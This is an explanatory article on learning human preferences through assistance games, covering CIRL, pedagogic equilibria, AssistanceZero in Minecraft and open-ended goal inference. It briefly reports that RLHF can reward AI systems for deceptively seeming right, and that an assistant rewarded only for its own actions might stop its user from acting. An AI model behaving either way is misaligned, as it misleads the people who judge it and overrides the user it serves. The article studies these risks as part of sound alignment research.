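# Learning human preferences through cooperation, and people who do not know or endorse what they prefer

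## What it means for an AI to learn a person's preferences through interaction

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people want, and preference learning is the part concerned with finding out what people want. In one approach, the AI system starts out uncertain about what a person values, treats her behaviour as evidence, and keeps learning while it helps her. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave this approach its founding mathematical model. Researchers now usually call the model an assistance game, in which a person and an AI assistant share the person's payoff, but only the person knows what it is. Most people are harder to help than the model assumes, because they may not know or endorse what they prefer.

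Alice, who has had some health trouble, asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for junk food. Three weeks later, she tells it to ignore that and order her a burger and fries. Should the assistant place the order? *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) opens with a similar case.

That depends on what Alice prefers, which could mean several things. Her *stated preference* is what she says she wants, and three weeks ago she said healthier food. Her *revealed preference* is what her choices suggest she wants, and tonight they suggest a burger. Her *endorsed preference* is the one she stands by when she reflects on it. We can't tell from her two messages which she endorses. The diet may be her considered wish and the burger a lapse, or she may have thought hard about the diet and concluded that it was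 making her miserable.

Economists have long inferred people's preferences from their choices, an approach known as revealed preference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that this approach promises a direct way to learn what a person prefers, and even to measure how much she prefers it. But a preference may not show in what a person does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Janet, who craves a yellow mango but has none and is unwilling to go shopping, so anyone watching her would see no sign of the craving. Choices can also mislead because people sometimes act on desires they would rather not have.

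The philosopher Harry Frankfurt provided terms for this in his 1971 paper, *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as eat a burger. A *second-order desire* is a desire to have some first-order desire. A teaching handout from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of wanting to want to concentrate on one's work. Frankfurt called a second-order desire a *second-order volition* when the person also wants the first-order desire to be the one that moves her to act. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving so as to understand them, but have no wish to take the drug. He has a second-order desire but not a second-order volition, because he does not want the craving to move him to act. Frankfurt's "unwilling addict" takes the drug while wanting a different desire to prevail. Alice may be in a mild version of the same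 position on a bad night.

Course notes on Frankfurt from Pomona College raise problems for defining an endorsed preference as a desire with a second-order volition behind it. A person could also have wishes about her second-order wishes, so it is unclear why the definition should stop at the second order. The higher-order desire also may not be what she really wants. Alice's wish to crave salad, for example, might come from years of adverts full of thin people, and she might be freer if she ignored it. Frankfurt's "wanton" addict never considers whether he wants to want the drug, so he may have no endorsed preference for an assistant to find.

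### Rewards, beliefs and the human model

Researchers represent Alice's feelings about dinner as numbers so that an assistant can compute with them. A *reward function* scores every outcome by how much the person values it. The scores depend on an unknown quantity, the *preference parameter*, written θ. For Alice, θ could simply be the weight she gives to health against taste. In this example, θ has only two possible values, to keep the arithmetic simple. A salad is worth one point more to Alice than a burger if she puts health first, and one point less if she puts taste first.

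The assistant does not know which of these is true, so it has a *belief*, which in this field means a probability for each possible value of θ. Suppose that after Alice's original request it assigns 80% to health first and 20% to taste first. When the burger order arrives, the assistant updates these probabilities using Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence. It multiplies each probability by how likely the order would be if that value of θ were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

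So how likely is a burger order from someone who puts health first? The assistant needs an assumption about how preferences turn into behaviour, and this assumption is its *human model*. The most common one treats people as *noisily rational*: they choose better options more often than worse ones, with random mistakes. In its usual form, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call Boltzmann rationality, the probability of a choice c is

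P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

where ∝ means "proportional to", E[U(c)] is the value that the person can expect from the choice, and β measures how reliably she picks the best option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to choosing perfectly.

With β = 1 and a one-point difference, Alice picks the meal she values more about 73% of the time and the other meal about 27% of the time. Multiplying 0.80 by 0.27 gives 0.216 for health first, and multiplying 0.20 by 0.73 gives 0.146 for taste first. After rescaling, the probability of health first drops from 80% to about 60%. With β = 3, the same order would lower it to about 17%, and with β = 0 it would stay at 80%. The numbers are invented, but what the method infers from one burger order does depend heavily on the assumed value of β, which one order cannot test.

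Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, gives the example of a chess player who loses because of a bad move. A machine that assumed every move was perfectly rational might well conclude that the player preferred to lose. Adding some noise to the model helps with occasional slips, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that human errors are often systematic. Framing can change what people choose, for example, and people misjudge very high and very low probabilities. Errors that lean in one direction do not cancel out, however many choices the assistant observes.

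Inferring what someone values from what she does is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning runs in the opposite direction, from rewards to behaviour. A machine that learned a person's reward function might adopt it as its own. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot that watches people in the morning can infer that they want coffee, but nobody wants the robot to seek coffee for itself. They avoid this problem by giving the robot the constant objective of maximising the person's reward, so that learning only makes it better at pursuing that objective.

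Researchers often score an assistant by its *regret*, the reward lost compared with the best available policy. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every situation. The exact comparison varies. For example, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues compare what the person and the assistant jointly achieved with what the best pair of policies in hindsight would have achieved.

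### Learning first, or learning while acting

Developers can use this machinery at two different times. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots, learns a reward first and optimises it afterwards. People mark which of two answers from a language model they like better, and engineers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then train the chatbot by trial and error to produce answers that score highly on the reward model. This process ends before Alice types her first message, and it relies mostly on other people's preferences.

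The alternative is to leave the question open during the task itself. After the burger order, the assistant with β = 1 believes there is a 60% chance that Alice puts health first. Suppose she eats the salad if it refuses the order. Compared with refusing, placing the order gains her one point if she puts taste first and loses her one point if she puts health first, an average loss of 0.2 points (0.4 − 0.6). An assistant that had to decide at once should therefore refuse. Now suppose it can first ask whether she really means to drop the diet, and the bother of being asked takes away 0.1 points. If she answers truthfully, the assistant places the order in the 40% of cases where that gains a point and refuses in the rest. The average gain is 0.3 points (0.4 − 0.1), which is better than either refusing or placing the order without asking.

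Russell argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that a machine loses nothing by replacing its uncertainty about the goal with a single averaged goal, provided no further evidence can arrive. If more evidence can arrive, the replacement is invalid because it ignores the value of learning more about the goal. Russell considers this flow of preference information at "run-time", while the system is working, the main difference between his proposal and the usual way of building AI.

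The two designs differ less sharply in practice. Companies can repeat RLHF with new comparisons, and a chatbot may learn to ask questions if the people comparing its responses prefer that. The designs also make similar assumptions about human psychology. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, RLHF and inverse reinforcement learning both assume that a reward function underlies human behaviour, so switching from one to the other does not by itself fix a bad model of that behaviour.

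Still, the timing affects what the training encourages. A system scored by people's judgements can raise its score by seeming right to them, even when it is wrong. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, list incentives for deceptive behaviour among the main drawbacks of RLHF, and argue that assistance games resolve these drawbacks by treating the user's goal as something the assistant cannot observe. They also acknowledge that decision problems under this sort of uncertainty are very hard to solve, and that researchers had previously explored assistance games only in simple settings.

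### The purpose put into the machine

The reason for wanting an open goal predates both designs. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) considered machines that act so fast and so irrevocably that nobody can intervene once they have started. He warned that anyone who starts such a machine needs to be certain beforehand that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". His example was a bottle factory run for maximum productivity, which could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

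Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat a smaller example from a well-known AI textbook. If a vacuum robot is rewarded for the act of cleaning up dirt, its best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again. In both cases, the goal looks reasonable until a machine pursues it literally.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the authors of the 2016 model, drew the conclusion that developers should stop putting in a finished purpose. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019) he gave them three principles to work from:

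1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine is uncertain at the start about what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

In *If We Succeed*, Russell counts commands, requests, permissions and even inaction as behaviour, along with ordinary choices. Alice's diet request and her burger order are therefore both evidence of her preferences, and neither automatically cancels the other.

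This approach is unusual because the machine is uncertain about its goal. Unlike a machine that is sure of its goal, it can benefit from being interrupted. If a person reaches for the off switch, the machine can learn from that, since she probably knows something about her preferences that it does not. Russell cites a result that an uncertain machine has, by its own estimate, nothing to lose from letting people switch it off. *Deference* means letting the person's decision stand, including a decision to stop the machine.

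The principles are much less clear about which preferences count. Russell's technical definition is "preferences among lotteries over complete futures", a ranking of every gamble over every way the world could go. Alice probably doesn't have such a ranking, and even if she does, the assistant probably can't learn much about it from her dinner order.

### Four assumptions about the person

The founding model assumes this problem does not arise, which is a reasonable way to start a theory. It gives the person a parameter θ and four convenient properties. Alice's burger order could result from the failure of any one of these properties, and the right response would depend on which one failed.

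1. The person knows her preferences, because she observes θ before the game begins. Alice may have had no idea how much she would miss burgers until she gave them up, and Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, warn that the usual methods can fail when people are still learning what they want.
2. She acts on her preferences sensibly, with random slips at worst. Tiredness, or a delivery app that always shows burgers at the top of the screen, can push Alice the same way every night.
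3. Her preferences stay fixed, since θ never changes during the game. Alice's tastes may shift over the months, and some of the shift may be *influence*, a change in her preferences that would not have happened without the assistant.
4. She endorses her preferences, or at any rate the model has no other standard by which to judge θ. Alice may know perfectly well that she wants the burger, order it on purpose, and wish that she didn't want it.

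## The original game: a person who knows what she wants and teaches it

In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine usually only watches a person act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued that this is a poor way to teach. Someone who wants a robot to make coffee could brew a cup as efficiently as possible while it watches, but it would learn more if she explained the steps and showed it where the spare coffee is. The robot could also ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or try making coffee itself and ruin the first few cups. A method that assumes she is simply doing the task well doesn't allow for these explanations, questions and attempts.

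Their model therefore makes the person a player too, who can choose her actions partly for what they will teach the assistant.

### The parts of the game

An assistance game consists of:

- a set of states that the world can be in
- a set of actions for the person and another for the assistant
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and both players' actions
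- Θ, the set of possible values of the preference parameter θ
- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_A; θ), which scores a state s, the person's action a_H and the assistant's action a_A
- P₀, a probability distribution over the starting state and θ, which both players know
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

Play begins with a random draw of the starting state and θ from P₀. The person sees θ and the assistant does not. At every step, both players observe the state, act, and see what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, the person's. The assistant's policy can use the history of states and actions but not the rewards, so it can't work out θ from its own score. The players are trying to maximise

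E[Σ γᵗ R(s_t, a_H,t, a_A,t; θ)]

which is the total discounted reward they can expect, averaged over the values of θ that P₀ allows.

This formula does not directly reward the person for teaching or the assistant for learning. She teaches when a better-informed assistant will bring her more reward later, and it learns for the same reason. θ stays fixed throughout the game. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues have since proved learning guarantees for repeated games in which θ can change from round to round.

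Fern and colleagues had already described a similar model in 2014, the "hidden-goal" problem, in which an assistant helps a person whose goal it cannot see. Laidlaw and colleagues credit both Fern's group and Hadfield-Menell's with introducing assistance games. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the hidden-goal problem as a special case of their own model, with θ standing for the goal, but note that Fern and colleagues modelled the person as part of the environment. An assistant can learn from such a person, but she has no reason to act differently when the assistant is watching.

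### What the assistant has to remember

Games with private information are usually very hard to solve. Each player has to guess what the other has seen, what the other believes about her, and so on. General methods for finding the best joint plan can take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem.

Assistance games are easier because only θ is private, and the person learns it once, at the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the two-player game into a planning problem for a single decision-maker. They imagine a coordinator who sees only what both players can see. At each step, the coordinator tells the assistant which action to take and gives the person a rule to apply to her own θ, such as "make staples if you prefer staples, and paperclips otherwise". A coordinator could reproduce any pair of policies this way, and the players could reproduce any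 coordinator's plan, so the best plan for the coordinator is also the best for the players.

The coordinator's problem is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), the standard model of one decision-maker who cannot see everything that matters. The number of possible hidden situations is only the number of world states multiplied by the number of values of θ. An optimal policy in a POMDP needs nothing from the past except a belief about the hidden part. So there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant uses only the current state and its belief about θ, and the person uses those and θ itself.

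Alice's burger order, for example, made her assistant less sure that she put health first, and a salad order would fully undo that change. After seeing one of each, the assistant can treat her exactly as if it had seen neither. This would be a mistake if her tastes were changing, but they are fixed in this game.

The coordinator still has many rules to choose from at every step. If θ has ten possible values and the person has three actions, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), describes methods that avoid most of this extra work and solve the game in roughly the time an ordinary POMDP of similar size would take. Even so, studies used about ten or fewer reward parameters until Laidlaw and colleagues tackled a far larger game.

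### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a two-move game to show why a person might teach an assistant what she wants. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. She moves first and can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The assistant sees what she made and can then make 90 of one item or 50 of each, and the game ends.

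When the assistant moves, no more evidence is coming, so it can act on the average θ under its belief. Suppose it knows that the person makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/3. If it sees two staples, its belief is spread evenly between 0 and 1/3, so it acts as if θ = 1/6.

Suppose the person behaves as an "expert", ignoring the assistant and making whichever two items are worth most to her. Two staples are worth 2(1 − θ), one of each is worth 1, and two paperclips are worth 2θ. She therefore makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above 0.5. She makes one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5.

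An assistant that expects this behaviour will respond to two staples by making 90 more. After seeing the two staples, it estimates that θ is 0.25 on average, so 90 staples are worth 67.5 and 50 of each are worth 50. By the same reasoning, it responds to two paperclips by making 90 more. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ = 0.5 and makes 50 of each, because 90 of either would be worth only 45.

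When θ = 0.49, the expert choice is two staples, worth 1.02. The assistant follows with 90 staples, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each item instead, hers are worth 1.00, but the assistant makes 50 of each, worth 50, for a total of 51. The second choice is better because she loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the assistant's.

Her three options, with the assistant's replies included, are:

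| She makes | The assistant makes | Total | Worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 of each | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92 paperclips | 92θ |

Making one of each beats making two staples when 51 > 92(1 − θ), which means θ > 41/92, or about 0.446. It beats making two paperclips when 51 > 92θ, which means θ < 51/92, or about 0.554. Between those values, making one of each is the better lesson, even though an expert would almost never choose it.

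The assistant has no reason to change its responses once it knows she is teaching. If she makes two staples, it now infers that θ is below 0.446, and making 90 more staples is still its best response. Each player's policy is the best response to the other's, which Hadfield-Menell calls a *pedagogic equilibrium*.

This example proves that in some games an expert demonstration is not the person's best reply to an assistant that expects one. The gain from teaching can be small. Averaged over all values of θ, the total rises only from 69 with expert behaviour to about 69.3 with teaching, because just 11% of possible people change what they do. But the result still matters to anyone building such systems. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect experienced users to depart from expert behaviour in order to teach faster, which would break the assumption that the software relies on.

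### Driving a robot around a grid

The gains were much larger in a navigation experiment. For the first half of each run, a simulated person steered a robot around a grid while the robot learned. The robot then started from a random square and collected reward on its own. The reward at each square depended on how close it was to several landmarks, and θ gave each landmark a weight between −1 and 1. The robot knew where the landmarks were but not their weights.

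The robot inferred the weights with a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning that expects a noisily rational demonstrator. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared two simulated people. The expert took the path with the most reward. The instructive one chose the path τ that maximised

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) adds up the landmark features along the path, so the first term is the reward she collects on the way. φ_θ is the average feature total the robot would expect from someone with weights θ. The second term penalises paths whose features differ from that average, and η sets how much reward she will give up to avoid the penalty. In one example, the expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little besides where that spot was. The instructive path visited both good areas on the map.

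The researchers ran both simulated people on 500 randomly chosen sets of weights, with either 3 or 10 features. Hadfield-Menell reports in his thesis that with 3 features, the robot's average regret was 11.3 after expert demonstrations and 0.2 after instructive ones. With 10 features, the averages were 16.1 and 4.3.

He also measured how far the inferred rewards were from the true ones. With 3 features, instructive demonstrations cut this error from 9.7 to 1.0. With 10 features, they cut it only from 15.3 to 13.3, even though regret fell by almost three quarters. The robot got much better at collecting reward while remaining quite wrong about θ, so some errors in θ evidently don't matter much for deciding where to drive.

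In a follow-up, the researchers varied how close to perfect the robot expected the person to be, which is set by β in the human model. The instructive demonstrations worked best at intermediate values. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from any path. If it expects perfection, she cannot show it which value of θ is hers, because many values have the same best path. If it allows for some imperfection, it expects different mixtures of paths for different values of θ, and she can pick a path that points to the right mixture. The assumed β therefore affects how much she can communicate, as well as how the robot interprets her mistakes.

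These results somewhat overstate how well teaching works. Both people were simulated, and the one who taught had an exact description of how the robot learned, which few real users have for any machine.

### Asking only when the answer matters

The assistant can also ask questions. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Rohin Shah and colleagues compared assistance with learning a reward first and acting on it afterwards. They argued that an assistant that learns and acts under a single policy can judge whether the answer to a question would change what it does, and ask only if it would.

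In the office supplies example, the assistant's best move before the person has made anything is to make 50 of each, which is worth 50 on average. If it knew θ exactly, it could choose the best option every time and average 67.8. A question that revealed θ would therefore be worth up to 17.8, minus the bother of answering it.

Suppose she has made two items and taught as well as she can. If both were staples, θ could still be anywhere from 0 to 0.446, but making 90 staples is the best choice for nearly all of that range. Across all three lessons, knowing θ exactly would now add less than 0.001 on average. An assistant meant to help her would therefore start making staples instead of asking more questions to narrow down θ.

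*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies assistance games in which the assistant finds out the true reward at a known time and can learn nothing about it before then. Until that time, the assistant should avoid actions that would spoil something the person may turn out to want. If Alice will confirm her dinner order in ten minutes, the assistant can wash the lettuce, which goes with either meal, but it shouldn't throw away the burger.

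A robot can also learn about people's preferences without any extra effort from them. In his dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, Shah points out that people have usually been living in a place before a robot arrives, and have already arranged it to suit themselves. The state of the room is therefore a clue to what they want, particularly what they want left alone, which they tend to forget to mention. A robot that simply adopted the reward it inferred this way would be biased towards keeping everything as it found it, so Shah uses the assistance model, in which the robot treats what it infers from the room as a starting belief and revises it as it interacts with the person.

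### Agreeing on what an action means

All of this requires the assistant to know how the person turns θ into behaviour. In the office supplies example, "one of each" is a useful signal because both players know which people would send it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program both players to follow an agreed plan. A designer can program the assistant to follow its part, but the person may not follow hers.

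Hadfield-Menell shows in his thesis that two policies can each be the best reply to the other and still make a poor team. In his example, a person demonstrates a task on a map where her feelings about lava don't affect which routes are best. Half of all possible people like lava, the other half dislike it just as strongly, and they agree on everything else. The assistant must later choose between a map with lava and one without.

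Several demonstration routes are equally good. If she picks one at random, her choice gives the assistant no information about whether she likes lava, and it can only guess which map she would prefer. Neither of them can do better by changing policy alone. Together, they could do better without using a worse route if they agreed on a code. For example, the left-hand route could mean she likes lava and the right-hand route that she doesn't. The reverse code would work equally well, but if she uses one and the assistant uses the other, it will choose the wrong map every time.

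A shared code could come from training the assistant with a stand-in for the person, which Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) tried in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*. They put two neural networks on a five-by-five grid with ten objects of two kinds. Only the stand-in's input specified which kind to collect, but both networks trained on a joint score. The networks had no channel for messages and could only move around the grid, a restriction the researchers chose hoping that the networks' habits would make sense to people.

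When the stand-in could move without penalty, the pair scored 4.6, compared with 4.0 for the stand-in alone. With a 0.4-point penalty for each of the stand-in's moves, the pair scored 3.6 and the stand-in alone scored 1.2. The assistant earned 3.2 of those 3.6 points, so the stand-in had found a way to show it what to collect with little movement. In other experiments, the assistant learned to seek out information and to ask questions through its movements. The researchers then replaced the stand-in with human users, who scored significantly higher with the assistant than without it, so at least in a simple collecting game, some of the code also worked with people.

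### Teaching and interpreting in one round

Both players could also reason their way to the same code. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of games where this works. They begin with a case where watching the person is not enough.

A person and an assistant are building one of two shapes out of blocks. Two blocks are already in place, one on top of the other. The person will add one block, then the assistant will add another. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The assistant starts 20% confident that the person wants A.

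She does want A, so she places her block at the side. If the assistant assumes she is just building efficiently, it expects someone who wants A to always do this and someone who wants B to do it half the time. Bayes' rule compares 0.2 × 1 with 0.8 × 0.5, which raises the probability of A to one third. The assistant still thinks B is more likely, so it puts the last block on top and completes the wrong shape. Putting her own block on top instead would have ruined shape A and convinced the assistant that she wanted B, so no move gets her the shape she wants.

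If the assistant starts with probability b on shape A, seeing her place a block at the side can raise that probability to at most 2b/(1 + b), which is below one half whenever b is below one third. More rational behaviour doesn't help, because a perfectly rational person who wants B still has two equally good moves. Lazarski (2026), in *One Step to Alignment*, a Princeton undergraduate thesis on the same problem, describes this as a hard bound on what a passive observer can infer. But the bound is on what can be inferred from a single action, and it arises when that action is best for more than one goal. If the two shapes needed different first blocks, watching her once would be enough to tell which she wanted.

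To get past the bound, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac build up a chain of imagined players:

1. A person who ignores the assistant and builds efficiently.
2. An assistant that takes her for the person in step 1, and usually but not always picks the action it thinks best.
3. A person who anticipates that assistant's response.
4. The assistant that will actually be used, which assumes it is watching the person in step 3.

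Suppose each correct block earns a point, each wrong block loses one, and the assistant in step 2 has β = 1. The assistant would follow a side block with another side block about 34% of the time, and a top block with another top block about 12% of the time. A person who wants B needs the assistant to choose the position she didn't. She can expect 1.32 points from starting at the side and 1.76 from starting on top, so she starts on top. A person who wants A can expect 0.68 from the side and −0.24 from the top, so she starts at the side. The final assistant can therefore take a side block as proof that the person wants A, however unlikely A seemed before.

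A person who wants B loses nothing by using this code, because both first moves were equally good for her. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that when every goal has its own signal and no signal reduces the reward, one round of this reasoning produces an optimal pair of policies for the whole game. Checking these conditions and computing the code takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions on each side, far less than solving a general assistance game. The office supplies example meets neither condition. Its three possible lessons are too few to identify every value of θ, and at θ = 0.49 choosing the better lesson loses 0.02 in reward.

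The guarantee also requires an extremely rational person. With β = 1 for the person and the same 20% starting belief, their formulas give A a probability of only about 31% after a side block, so the assistant still builds the wrong shape. With β = 3 the probability is about 53%, just enough for the assistant to build A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method by computing beliefs like these for the block game, so their test doesn't show whether people would think of the code.

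They call their assistant corrigible because the person can steer it to her goal whatever it believed beforehand. Whether it should accept correction from someone who may be mistaken is a separate question. They also acknowledge an objection from earlier work, that an assistant which expects to be taught may do badly with people who aren't teaching. This happens in the block game. If people who want B place their first block at the side half the time, the assistant that expects teaching builds the wrong shape every time they do, which is 40% of all cases. The assistant that assumes efficient building is wrong only for the 20% of people who want A.

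Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their assistant gives the person more control, even if its assumptions about her are inaccurate. In the block game, this is true in the sense that everyone has a move that gets her the shape she wants. With the other assistant, someone who wants A has no such move. But someone who wants B now has to know to start on top, whereas either block would have worked with the other assistant.

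## Assistants that learn goals during the task: a Minecraft builder and language models that ask

The block game had only two possible shapes, so the assistant could consider each in turn. Laidlaw and colleagues made an assistance game from a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, in which a person and an assistant build a house together and only the person can see the plan. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, far too many for the assistant to consider each one.

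The building space has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding either air or one of nine kinds of block. Both players can move around, place blocks and break them. The preference parameter θ is the target house, taken from a collection of houses people had built in Minecraft. Placing or breaking a block earns a point if it brings the building closer to the target house and loses a point otherwise, so an assistant that is 60% sure a block belongs somewhere can expect to gain 0.2 points (0.6 − 0.4) by placing it. Digging the foundation takes little knowledge of the target house, while adding the decorations takes a lot.

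The researchers first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, but it didn't work. A simulated builder completed 71% of the house alone in 200 actions, and did about the same with the PPO assistant. Most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing.

Several adjustments got the assistant to build 7% of the house. One was to reward it only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the person from acting so that it can do the work itself.

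### Guessing the plan and searching ahead

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the plan from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by simulating possible continuations before each move. AlphaZero knows the rules and what counts as winning. The assistant knows neither the plan nor what the person will do next, so it uses a neural network to predict both. From the history of the game, the network estimates:

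- which of the assistant's possible actions look promising
- how much reward is still to come
- which block belongs at each position in the finished house
- what the person will do next.

The third estimate is the assistant's belief about θ. The network gives a probability for each of the ten block types at each position, which takes about 11,000 numbers, because no computer could store a separate probability for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. This format can't record that two walls must match, but whether a block is correct depends only on its own position. The network can revise its estimates for the whole house after every action, so seeing stone in one wall can still raise the probability it gives to stone in the other.

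The assistant then plans with a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which runs many short simulations of the game:

1. Choose an action for the assistant, favouring those that did well in earlier simulations and promising ones that the search has rarely tried.
2. Draw an action for the person from the network's prediction.
3. Work out the resulting state of the building, and score both actions by their average reward under the belief.
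4. Repeat until the simulation reaches a new situation, then use the network's estimate of the reward still to come.
5. Use the total to update the average score of each action along the way.

After enough simulations, the assistant favours the action that the search chose most often.

During training, the assistant plays many games with a simulated person. The researchers know the plan for each game, so they can train the network to predict it. They also train the network to predict the person's actions and the later rewards, and to choose the same actions as the search.

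With the same simulated builder, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the house. The builder's actions fell from 200 to 158, and the pair completed 80% of the house. The trained network did equally well without searching, so it needed the search only for training. When the researchers removed the layers that carry information from earlier steps, the assistant contributed nothing.

### Where the simulated builder comes from

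An assistant trained this way is only useful if the simulated person behaves enough like a real one. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human behaviour. Two learned to build by maximising reward, including one that was roughly noisily rational. In three minutes, both completed about 80% of a house, while real people completed 25%. Both also predicted people's next actions poorly.

Three other models learned to imitate recordings of five people building houses in 18 sessions. In half of the sessions, an experienced player acted as the assistant. These models predicted single actions well, but their small mistakes accumulated. The one trained on all the recordings completed 71% of a house in 20 minutes, while people completed 95%.

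The last three models used piKL, a method that starts from the copied behaviour and uses search to push it towards higher reward. The version based on all the recordings completed 26% in three minutes and 91% in 20, close to the human pace. The researchers trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested every assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with the piKL models performed best, and those trained with the two reward-maximising models performed worst.

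This weakens the founding model's second assumption, that people act sensibly apart from random slips. AssistanceZero can work with a human model that includes people's actual habits. But the researchers could learn how θ produces behaviour because they had chosen θ and shown it to the players. Nobody can look up Alice's θ, so researchers could not use recordings of her dinner orders to separate her habits from her preferences in the same way.

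### Comparisons with other methods and with people

Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two simpler methods. An autocomplete assistant predicted the builder's next action and took it when confident, much as GitHub Copilot completes code. An imitation assistant started from the same network and learned to copy the experienced player from the recordings, which resembles supervised fine-tuning, the stage of chatbot training before RLHF. All three assistants worked with the piKL builder.

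| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The comparison somewhat favours AssistanceZero, because it had trained with this same simulated builder. The imitation assistant had only nine sessions of expert help to copy. The researchers did not test full RLHF, partly because it is hard to judge whether a single step left or right was helpful. So the result doesn't show that assistance games beat RLHF, the method they are supposed to replace.

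The study with people is better evidence that the assistant helps. Sixteen participants each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in varying orders and without knowing which assistant they had. On average, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation assistant and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

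Participants were impressed by how the assistant handled corrections. If it built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it would break the others, because it treated the broken block as evidence of how high the person wanted the whole wall to be.

The other three assumptions hold in this game. The person knows the plan because her screen displays it, the plan never changes, and the game cannot represent her wishing for a different house.

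### Goals that nobody can list in advance

The 10⁴⁰⁰ houses form a known set because each is an arrangement of the same ten block types, whereas requests in a conversation can be about anything. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a woman who asks a shopping assistant for cake ingredients. She later says that she wants a vanilla cake for 12 people, then that it must contain no dairy, and finally that she prefers certain brands.

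They replace θ with a set of goals in ordinary language, which can grow, shrink or change during the conversation, and call the result an *open-universe assistance game*. The reward is the number of current goals that have been met. Each goal counts equally, which would be a bad rule for someone with a dairy allergy, because "no dairy" would matter no more than a favourite brand of sugar.

Nobody can solve such a game exactly. Ma and colleagues approximate a solution with a method called GOOD, which uses a language model to do three things as the conversation goes on:

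1. Propose sets of goals the user might have, including goals she hasn't mentioned.
2. Remove sets that no longer seem likely or relevant.
3. Rank the rest, so that the assistant can act on the likely ones and ask about the others.

In one version, the language model ranks the sets through a tournament, comparing two at a time and picking the one that better fits the conversation. The winner gets two win points and the loser gets two loss points, with separate rules for ties. A set with α win points and β loss points scores α/(α + β), so three wins and one loss give 6/8, or 75%. The assistant acts on sets with a high score and a low variance.

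This score serves as a belief, but it measures how often a language model picks one description over another. Running more comparisons would lower the variance even if the user said nothing new.

Ma and colleagues tested the ranking on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the correct answer was among the 20 candidates, the tournament always picked it, while simpler prompts did so 56% to 63% of the time. When the system had to generate the candidates itself, the tournament's accuracy was 33%, no better than that of a language model that answered the question directly. Ranking candidate goals therefore seems to be easier than generating the right one.

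The researchers also tried GOOD on grocery shopping, household robot and coding tasks. In every domain, at least one version matched or beat assistants without an explicit list of goals, at a somewhat higher cost. Language models played the users from written profiles and did most of the scoring. In a small check, human ratings of the final results agreed closely with the automatic scores.

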